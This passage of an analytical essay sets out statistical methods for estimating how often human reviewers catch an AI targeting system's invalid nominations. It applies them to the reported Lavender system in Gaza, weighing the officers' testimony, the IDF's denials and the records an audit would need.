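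People do follow the same bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, 28% of radiologists and 42% of physicians in internal and emergency medicine gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received inaccurate advice. If we paired the internal and emergency physicians at random, both members of about one pair in six would have always followed the bad advice, and their identical wrong answers would look like independent confirmations.

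Adding reviewers doesn't help if they share the same weakness. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and shows that every estimate comes from how often pairs and trios of tests agree. It concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when the errors aren't independent. If two officers trust the score and a third compares the address with recent imagery, the procedure will tend to count the third officer's lone rejections as mistakes, because the other two didn't reject those targets.

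Statistical checks offer limited protection against dependent errors. With two reviewers and two districts, the model has as many unknowns as data points, so a good fit isn't evidence that the model is right. With more reviewers an evaluator can test the fit, but van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, showed that such tests can have trouble detecting dependent errors. Statisticians have also built models that allow for dependence, but according to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, studies have found that models with different kinds of dependence can all fit well and still give different error rates. Spencer, in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, examined the problem of dependent errors in estimates of how often juries reach the right verdict, since jurors who hear the same convincing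 but mistaken witness can agree and be wrong.

The requirement that reviewers be equally accurate in both districts is just as fragile, because a district with more invalid nominations probably has different kinds of error. Suppose X and Y make independent errors but catch a quarter fewer invalid targets in the south, 30% and 45% instead of 40% and 60%. The calculation then puts X's catch rate at 25%, lower than the true rate in either district, and the shares of nominations that are invalid at 36% and 52%, when they are 10% and 30%.

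Treating one reviewer's decisions as the truth avoids the algebra but biases the estimate. Walter and Irwig, reviewing studies without a definitive test, describe the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right. If the evaluator took Y's northern decisions as correct, X would appear to have caught 33 of the 150 nominations that Y rejected, or 22%, when the true rate is 40%. If the senior and junior officers tend to miss the same invalid targets, the estimate can instead be too high.

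The best remedy is a second reviewer with different evidence. The operator under study would see the usual file, while a separate team would judge the same nominations from other sources, without the machine's score. The team doesn't need to be highly accurate, but it must do better than chance, and its mistakes must be unrelated to the operator's. Separate databases aren't enough if both contain the same informant's report.

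Evaluators who can verify some cases can also investigate only the nominations that at least one reviewer rejected. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, studied the medical equivalent, where doctors confirm disease only in people with at least one positive result. Suppose Operator A and a second reviewer judge the same 1,000 nominations, and auditors find that the second reviewer's rejections include 60 invalid targets, 24 of which A also rejected. If the reviewers' errors are independent, A's estimated catch rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. But if the two tend to catch the same invalid targets and 36 of the 60 overlap, the estimate rises to 60%, even though A still caught only 40 of the 100 invalid targets among the nominations.

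### Operators with comparable caseloads

Suppose software assigns each nomination to one operator at random. Apart from chance, all operators then face the same share of invalid targets. If one operator approves everything, post-strike assessment of that operator's targets reveals the share, say 10%.

Operator A works from the same queue and approves 95% of nominations, and 6.3% of the resulting strikes were invalid. A therefore approved invalid targets equal to 0.95 × 0.063, or 6%, of all nominations. Invalid targets made up 10% of the queue, so A must have caught the other 4 percentage points, a catch rate of 40%. A rejected 5% of nominations in total, so the remaining 1 point was valid targets wrongly rejected, or 1.1% of all valid targets. These estimates were made without examining any rejected nominations.

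The calculation assumes that every approved target is struck and correctly assessed, and it needs many strikes. With 1,000 nominations per operator, the 95% interval for A's catch rate is about 22% to 58%. No commander should order an officer to approve everything to measure catch rates, because the information would come from attacks on invalid targets.

Without such an operator, the evaluator can still put limits on the invalid share. It is at least the share of nominations that were invalid and got through. It is at most that figure plus the operator's rejection rate, the value it would have if every rejection was correct. Operator C in the next table rejects only 1% of nominations, so C's record limits the invalid share to a one-point range. Combining the three records gives a range of 9.5% to 10.3%.

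| Operator | Rejection rate | Missed invalid targets, as a share of all nominations | Invalid share possible from this record alone | Catch rate, from all three records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6.0% | 6.0% to 11.0% | 37% to 42% |
| B | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% to 14.5% | 0% to 8% |
| C | 1% | 9.3% | 9.3% to 10.3% | 2% to 10% |

We can also rank some operators without knowing the invalid share. An operator who only becomes stricter will reject more nominations and miss the same number of invalid ones or fewer. B rejects more nominations than C but also misses more invalid ones, so B can't be a stricter version of C and must be worse at telling valid nominations from invalid ones.

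Random caseloads also help explain a low d′. When Bakalar and colleagues scored Facebook's labellers against an expert's verdicts, a low d′ could mean that the posts were hard to judge or that the labellers rushed. Operators who share a queue receive equally hard files, so file difficulty can't explain why one has a much lower d′ than the others. If every operator's d′ is low, either explanation is still possible.

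### Pneumonia and the radiologists who miss more

Computer scientists call the underlying problem selective labels, meaning that a person's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have missed the court date. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down.

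In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied a medical decision that closely resembles targeting. Radiologists in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals decide, together with the treating physician, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A patient sent home with untreated pneumonia will usually come back, so doctors learn of the missed diagnosis, much as an invalid target may be discovered after an officer approves it. But once a patient takes antibiotics, doctors often cannot tell whether the pneumonia was real, so a mistaken diagnosis stays hidden, as does an officer's rejection of a valid target.

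The study covered 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. A miss was an undiagnosed patient who received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnosis to one at the 90th raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile for misses raised the chance of going home with undetected pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

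Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed. Chan and colleagues concluded that radiologists differ in how well they read X-rays, and estimated that skill explains 39% of the variation in their decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

Calculating the radiologists' actual catch rates required knowing what share of patients had pneumonia. From the radiologists' records alone, the share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 7.3%. The narrower estimate of 5.1% came from a statistical model that relied on assumptions about how the evidence was distributed. The estimated catch rates changed substantially across that range, but the finding that radiologists differed in skill did not.

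The model also implied that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as nearly seven times as bad as a needless diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists then have good reason to diagnose more often, and making everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm. Similarly, if a commander worries more about striking civilians than about losing targets, requiring all reviewers to have the same approval rate would push the weakest to approve nominations they have good reason to doubt.

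### Extrapolating to full approval

Bail research offers a method for cases where no reviewer approves everything. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares how often New York City judges released white and Black defendants who posed the same risk. This required the average risk in each group, but the researchers could observe misconduct only among defendants whom judges had released. Among the people released by a "supremely lenient" judge, who releases nearly everyone, the misconduct rate would be close to the average for all defendants. No such judge existed, so the researchers extrapolated from the judges with the highest release rates. They found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently.

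An evaluator could draw the same kind of line through operators' records. Suppose three operators approve 90%, 94% and 98% of a shared queue, and 5%, 6.5% and 8% of their strikes turn out invalid. A straight line through these points gives an invalid rate of 8.75% at 100% approval, which implies that the strictest operator caught 49% of the invalid targets.

The line may not stay straight over the last 2% of nominations, because even the most lenient operator found these suspicious and a much larger share of them may be invalid. The most lenient operator's record limits the possible error, since it puts the invalid share of the queue between 7.8% and 9.8%. The strictest operator's catch rate is then between 43% and 54%, whatever the shape of the curve. High approval rates, which critics take as a sign of rubber-stamping, make this kind of measurement easier because they leave few outcomes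 unseen.

Comparing reviewers helps much less when the machine makes few mistakes. If the most lenient operator rejects 1% of nominations and approves invalid targets that make up another 0.5%, the invalid share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on how many of the rejections were correct. That operator's catch rate could then be anywhere from zero to 67%.

### Random assignment in a targeting unit

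*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out two conditions for comparisons of this kind. Cases must be assigned in a way that is unrelated to their hidden characteristics, and the decision-makers must differ in how they decide. A unit could meet the first condition by having software send each nomination to the next free officer and log the assignment before anyone opens the file, so that officers can't pick their own files and supervisors can't send difficult ones to senior staff. If a night shift gets more nominations from one sensor, the evaluator should compare officers only within that shift. Every officer must also work to the same rules and nomination threshold.

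Chan and colleagues relied on hospitals giving each X-ray to whichever radiologist was on call, and compared radiologists within the same hospital at similar times. They then checked whether 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders predicted which radiologist read the image. The differences between radiologists' cases were small but detectable, so they repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 hospital groups, where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, and the pattern was stronger there. A targeting evaluator could run the same check with the type of target, the source, the machine's score and the district.

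Several people usually handle a target nomination before a strike, just as several people contribute to a pneumonia diagnosis. Assigning radiologists at random isolates their effect on the diagnosis. Likewise, assigning intelligence officers at random while lawyers and commanders work as usual would show how much the choice of officer changes the final result.

If random assignment is impossible, an evaluator might try to predict the status of rejected nominations from approved ones with similar files. This fails when officers act on something the file doesn't contain, such as a telephone call. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range instead of a single answer. An evaluator could also ask experts what they think the unseen outcome would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert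 Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates them separately from patients with known outcomes. Evaluators should also keep experts' guesses about rejected nominations separate from verified strikes.

### Errors in the strike labels

Even with perfect randomisation, comparing caseloads depends on correct labels for the struck targets, though some labelling errors cancel out. If assessors recognise only half of the invalid targets each operator approves, they halve both the count of A's misses and the total found for the operator who approves everything, so A's estimated catch rate stays at 40%.

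The errors don't cancel when assessors overlook the same mistakes as the operators. An assessor who works from the same files as A, as in the earlier example, would recognise 45 of the 100 invalid targets struck by the operator who approves everything, but only about 16 of A's 60 misses. A's catch rate then appears to be 65%. False labels make the catch rate look too low. If the assessor recognises every invalid target but also wrongly labels 2% of valid ones as invalid, A's estimated catch rate is 34%.

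Measurements of radiologists' misses are also imperfect, since some patients go to a different hospital or become ill only after the first X-ray. But a sick patient has a reason to return, and a second doctor can test for the disease. After a strike, an assessor may have only the intelligence that led to the attack.

### Reporting a range

The catch rate from either approach depends on assumptions, so an evaluator should publish the range that remains when the doubtful ones are relaxed. In the two-district example, the evaluator should report that reviewer X behaves as if there were two kinds of nomination, rejecting 40% of one kind and 10% of the other. These kinds may not match invalid and valid targets. X's catch rate is still a weighted average of the two rates, so it lies between 10% and 40%, provided X is equally likely to reject every nomination of a given kind. For the two officers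 who follow the score, the range is 2% to 90%, so the data barely narrow down their catch rates.

For random caseloads, the main doubt is whether assessors recognise an operator's misses as often as they recognise invalid targets in general. In the example with hidden errors, an evaluator who assumes equal recognition estimates A's catch rate at 65%. One who assumes that assessors are half as likely to recognise A's misses estimates it at 30%. The evaluator should report both figures, the reason for choosing a factor of two, and any independent site visits that support it. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a similar medical method, which gives upper and lower limits for a test's accuracy when the reference standard is imperfect.

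## What the Lavender reports do and do not show

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, published with its Hebrew partner site Local Call on 3 April 2024, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting software. +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, which published its own report. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and the human check for junior suspects took seconds.

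Neither the officers nor the army has published how many nominations reviewers approved or rejected. Without those counts and some knowledge of which rejections were correct, nobody can calculate a catch rate, a wrongful-rejection rate or a d′ for the people who reviewed Lavender's output. The officers' claims, if true, can still set limits on some of these quantities.

### 37,000 people marked

Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior. One of the four, a senior officer whom +972 calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold.

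The figure counts the people on a list at one setting, and the number of decisions could be much smaller. Officers first had to locate a marked person at home, so people the army never located might never have come up for approval. One source recalled personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes, and B. spoke of killing thousands of people. Neither number is a total, and the sources did not say how many people reviewers rejected as targets.

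Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender and international law in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they cite an even larger figure, a claim by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems that 850,000 targets were detected in real time between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Woodcock suggests that the army may therefore have targeted half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. But a target can be detected without being nominated, let alone approved, and the total also covers Lebanon and may count the same vehicle or person many times.

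### Ninety per cent accuracy

About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

The reported audit checked a sample of Lavender's nominations, so it gives an estimate of the invalid share, about 10%, but does not show how many invalid nominations the officers caught.

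Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the 90% figure, less than the other doubts about it. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly identified, the 95% interval would be roughly 86% to 93%.

The 90% "accuracy" figure can mislead because it applies only to the people Lavender had marked. If it held for all 37,000 of them, 3,700 would have been marked by mistake. If Gaza had 40,000 militants among its 2.3 million people, Lavender would then have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the other residents. Software that marked nobody would have classified about 98% of the population correctly. A machine can therefore be very good at telling militants from civilians and still list one civilian for every nine militants, because there are so many more civilians.

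It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 first describes the test as one of affiliation with Hamas, but later uses a narrower standard, stating that 10% of the people marked were not members of its military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, and one in ten of the people they accepted were police officers, clerks or former members, the invalid share under the IDF's stated legal rule was 19%.

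The measured error rate also depends on what evidence the checkers used. Sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A checker who looked only at the phone's history might have missed the second kind of mistake. If checkers recognised only half of the invalid targets in their sample, the true invalid share was 20%, rather than the 10% they found.

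Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Since the starting data contain no confirmed civilians, developers can't use them to count how many civilians the software misclassifies, and need a separate check like the one the sources described. Nobody outside the army has examined that check, and Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the one-in-ten figure is not an independently audited error rate.

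### A threshold that moved

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that commanders were constantly demanding more targets. At times, he said, the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Woodcock and Rehak add that the military lowered the threshold when aircraft were ready and targets had run out.

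The sources did not give the threshold at which staff drew their sample, so the 90% figure may not apply to the peak list. People added by lowering the threshold resemble known operatives less than those already listed, and a larger share of them are probably invalid. Suppose the list held 20,000 people when staff drew their sample, 2,000 of them invalid, and 30% of the 17,000 people added later were invalid. The longer list would contain 7,100 invalid targets, or 19%.

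That is why multiplying 37,000 by 10% is unreliable. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster, does this to estimate that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The result is correct only if the error rate at the peak matched the rate in the sample.

In signal detection terms, lowering the threshold biases the whole targeting process more towards attack, even if reviewers' behaviour stays the same. An evaluator would need to know which threshold applied on each day.

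### Twenty seconds per target

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each target at this stage, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". Later accounts have made the claim stronger. Rehak, for instance, writes that supervisors spent at most 20 seconds, whereas +972 reported what one officer normally did.

If B.'s description is typical, it is evidence that officers didn't examine the files, because nobody could read the intelligence on a stranger in that time. The description doesn't give a catch rate, and nobody has published the timed test cases that would set a limit on d′ for Lavender's files.

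The numbers also make it doubtful that the length of the list forced officers to hurry. Fifty checks at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. Twenty officers working 12-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people in about 26 days. They had other work, such as locating targets, and commanders wanted strikes quickly. But according to the sources, officers had no duty to look at the raw intelligence, and one who defended the practice said that junior militants weren't worth the manpower. More staff would not have helped much if officers still had no duty to look at that intelligence.

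### If officers checked only that the target was male

Sources said that before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant, officers only had to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said that officers could tell from the person's voice whether the target was a man. He said they made fuller checks at first but dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

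If that description is accurate, it supports a much firmer conclusion than the 20 seconds do. An officer who rejects a nomination only when the target appears female will approve every invalid man. The catch rate therefore can't exceed the share of invalid nominations that appeared female:

catch rate ≤ invalid nominations that appeared female ÷ all invalid nominations

The officer would also wrongly reject some valid targets, for example when a militant's wife was using his phone. The table assumes that this happens with 1% of valid nominations, that the officer never misjudges a voice, and that 100 of every 1,000 nominations are invalid.

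| Invalid nominations that appeared female | Catch rate | Invalid targets approved | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 98 | 98.9% | 0.3 |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 90 | 98.1% | 1.0 |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 70 | 96.1% | 1.8 |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50 | 94.1% | 2.3 |

In the bottom row, the officer's d′ is higher than Operator A's 2.0, although this officer has never opened a file and has approved every man who was an invalid target. All of the discrimination comes from a crude check of whether the target appeared male. Among nominations that appeared male, the officer does not distinguish valid from invalid targets, so an evaluator should report results for men and women separately.

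The bottom row would be realistic if Lavender's mistakes were spread evenly over the population, since half would then be women. They probably weren't, because the software looked for people who resembled known operatives. B. said that most of its mistakes occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If that is literally true, the catch rate was below 50%. But B. may have meant only the mistakes that ended in a strike, which would nearly all be men because the check had already removed the women. Another source mentioned militants giving phones to a friend or a wife, so some of the mistakes were presumably women.

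It is also unclear whether the staff drew their accuracy sample before or after anyone removed the women. If they drew it afterwards, 10% of the people who passed the check were invalid, and the invalid share of everyone Lavender marked was higher.

This limit applies only if the male check was the only check. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, summarising an investigation by The Washington Post, reports that soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used face-recognition software to compare them with the Lavender database. Such a comparison could have revealed that a target's brother had his phone, but it would not have caught the error if the database had correctly identified a civil defence worker and wrongly treated him as a militant. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting*,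 also discusses Lavender and face recognition together. An evaluator would need to know when the army used the photographs, for which targets, and whether a failed match stopped a strike.

### Damage assessment after strikes on junior targets

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had also been killed. The sources told +972 Magazine that the army stopped doing this for junior militants marked with the help of AI, to save time. Officers did not know how many civilians each strike killed, or even whether it killed the target. One said the air force reported only that the building had been blown up.

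If so, the army has no routine record from which anyone could estimate what share of these strikes were invalid. The old procedure was an imperfect substitute, because a mourning relative's call can confirm that a man is dead but often not whether he was a fighter.

Three sources also said they had witnessed a strike on a family home that the target had already left. Another said his team had understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families were inside. The failure was in the last check on the man's location, not in the officer's approval of his membership.

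Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the IDF denies ignoring the results of its strikes. The IDF's 2024 reply promised thorough investigation only of exceptional incidents, so it could be true even if the army had no routine check on junior targets. TRT Haber reports that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. It also relays a claim from +972 that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist, which would make those records circular.

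### What the IDF's reply covers

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database", denied using AI to predict who is a terrorist, and pointed to directives that require an independent examination of each target. In a separate statement to +972, the IDF described its software as auxiliary tools that help officers.

The IDF's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the officers' accounts of what they did. The directives could have required an independent examination that units replaced with a check of the target's sex in the first weeks of the war. The IDF gave no figures for how many people analysts examined, how many they rejected or how long the examinations took.

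The IDF also said that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. This does not contradict the officers, who said that they treated it as one. If the entries in a database include a score, officers can sort by that score and use the database as a list of nominations.

According to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF wrote on its website that the goal for one of its targeting tools was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. The tool was apparently the Gospel, which recommends buildings. Analysts who copied the machine would meet that goal, and officers who know that their commanders want agreement have a reason not to reject its recommendations.

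### Reasons to doubt the sources

All six officers are anonymous. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders can't fully judge whether the claims are true without full access to the IDF's systems. The most important details about the review, including the 20 seconds, come mainly from one of the six, B.

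The sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. According to the 2024 article, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, the two periods hardly overlap. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who reported the story, later said in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the male check remained the only supervision for many months, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths. The officers may have served in different units, but the number of people the check failed to protect depends heavily on which account is correct.

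Intelligence officers may also have seen only part of the process. In NAZA, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, 24 unnamed Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing of Gaza. Great Reporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports the military's objection that such staff often saw only the early planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. B. said that an assessment of civilian harm followed his check. If a later reviewer also examined whether the man was a fighter, the whole process could have had a higher catch rate than B. did. The film-makers reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations, and that they compared testimony with classified documents.

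The film adds fewer independent witnesses on this point than its number of interviewees suggests. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that +972, Local Call and the Guardian had already published much of the material. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the interviewees don't corroborate one another because they discuss different subjects. For example, one describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives, and another describes soldiers burning homes. The newspaper also faults the film-makers for not seeking the army's response before release, though the 2024 article included the army's response.

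Academic work doesn't confirm the reports either. Woodcock and Rehak say they relied on journalism with anonymous sources, and argue that the accounts are technically plausible and would explain the images of destruction from Gaza. But those images can't show whether the army attacked many invalid targets or killed many civilians while attacking valid ones.

Abraham's politics are another reason for caution. He calls the war a genocide, and The Washington Times questioned his detachment. He said on the podcast that when he has only testimony, he looks for at least three sources and often uses four or five. He approaches most of them himself, so they aren't a random sample of officers, and unhappy officers may be more likely to agree to talk.

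Some of the six sources, however, defended what they had done. B. said that he trusted the statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Officers who approve of a procedure have little motive to invent flaws in it. Several sources also admitted conduct for which they could be prosecuted, which makes lying less attractive, though anonymity reduces that risk.

Great Reporter describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that the permission to risk up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter came from an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. This makes the officers' account of the rules for civilian harm more credible, but it doesn't confirm how they checked who the target was.

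### Reasons to doubt the denial

The IDF has an interest in denying the reports, and it has the records that could refute them. It could have released a total of rejected nominations at any time since April 2024, but it has not. Secrecy explains withholding names and methods better than withholding a count, although a count could reveal something about the pace of operations. The army also changed its account within weeks when reporters asked about its casualty database.

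A public lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IDF doesn't use AI to predict who is a terrorist. In 2023 the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a tool that finds "dangerous people". His slides, which +972 obtained, show that it learns from data on Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said that staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. The army first used this tool in Gaza in 2021, and it may not be the software that the six officers used in 2023. But his account is separate from the officers' and closely matches their description of Lavender.

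Human Rights Watch (2024) also drew on material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. Great Reporter, describing that work, mentions methods that link people to armed groups through social connections, shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address, all of which are common among displaced civilians. Human Rights Watch cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible.

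Strong evidence contradicts the military's denial that it used a scoring system for people. The lecture and the published material don't show how long officers spent looking at a file, so the dispute over the quality of review is still between anonymous testimony and an official description of procedure.

### Did the officers rubber-stamp?

Officers probably caught few invalid targets among junior suspects when their only check was whether the target was male, but nobody can quantify this. Officers who followed that procedure caught no invalid men, and the sources' description of Lavender's errors suggests that most were men. The claim fails for any period in which officers also examined the intelligence.

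The reports don't establish that officers were unable to tell invalid targets from valid ones, and one detail suggests otherwise. When staff manually checked several hundred people, they judged about one in ten to be a mistake. Unless those staff had evidence that ordinary reviewers lacked, people with time to look could recognise at least some invalid targets. A low catch rate would then be the result of the procedure, which officers could change by opening the files, and not evidence that their d′ was zero.

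The testimony is most direct on the claim that officers did not examine the evidence. Several sources said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence, and B. described what he did instead. The IDF's directives contradict this, but officers may not always have followed them. It is reasonable to believe that some officers worked this way for some weeks, but not that all Israeli targeting did so throughout the war. The sources said that senior commanders received closer attention.

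### American assurances during the war in Iran

American officials gave a similar assurance during the 2026 war in Iran, that humans make the decisions. That can be true whatever the catch rate, because a person who approves every nomination has still made a decision on each one. Even critics often accept this part of the official account, and the dispute is about how closely the person reviews each nomination. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, describes Lavender as a data-processing system and acknowledges that a person separately decides whether to strike.

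Knowing that a human approved the strike on the Minab school isn't enough to determine whether that person could have detected the error. To help determine this, an assurance of human approval would have to specify what approvers must examine and how many nominations they rejected because the target was invalid.

The American military has also reportedly been unable to say whether it used AI in a given strike. If its records don't identify which nominations came from software, an evaluator can't sample them, estimate what share were invalid, or compare that share with the one for analysts' nominations. Commanders can't check their own assurances either, because they don't know which decisions to review. Recording the origin of each nomination would solve this for future strikes, as long as the record covered software that ranked or located a target as well as software that first proposed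 it.

### Records that would settle the dispute

An auditor with security clearance could answer most of the questions about Lavender without publishing any names. The necessary records are:

- every nomination of a person that reached an officer, including those that officers rejected or analysts withdrew, with the score and the threshold in force that day;
- each decision, with its time, the reviewer's post and the reason for any rejection, and a separate code for targets who appeared female;
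- the orders that introduced and ended the male-only check, with dates and the units they covered;
- the original accuracy sample, including its size, the threshold, the definition of affiliation, the evidence checkers used and their verdict on each person;
- a copy of each file as the officer saw it, and the log of which documents the officer opened;
- the results of any face comparison or other later check, and whether a failure stopped the strike;
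- whatever the army learned after each strike about who died, kept separate from the label "terrorist" in the strike log.

Estimating the share of invalid targets that operators caught would still require auditing a sample of cases, and the outside evidence needed for that audit may no longer exist for many people killed in 2023.

A count of the men whom officers rejected as invalid targets would be much easier to produce. Suppose officers reviewed 10,000 junior nominations, of which 800 were invalid. If they had examined each one independently and caught even 5% of the invalid men, the log would contain about 40 such rejections. If it contained none, the officers' account that they checked only the target's sex would be very hard to dispute. Several hundred would refute that account, at least for the units and weeks in which the rejections occurred. The auditor could then verify a few dozen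 of them to find out whether the officers had identified invalid targets better than chance.
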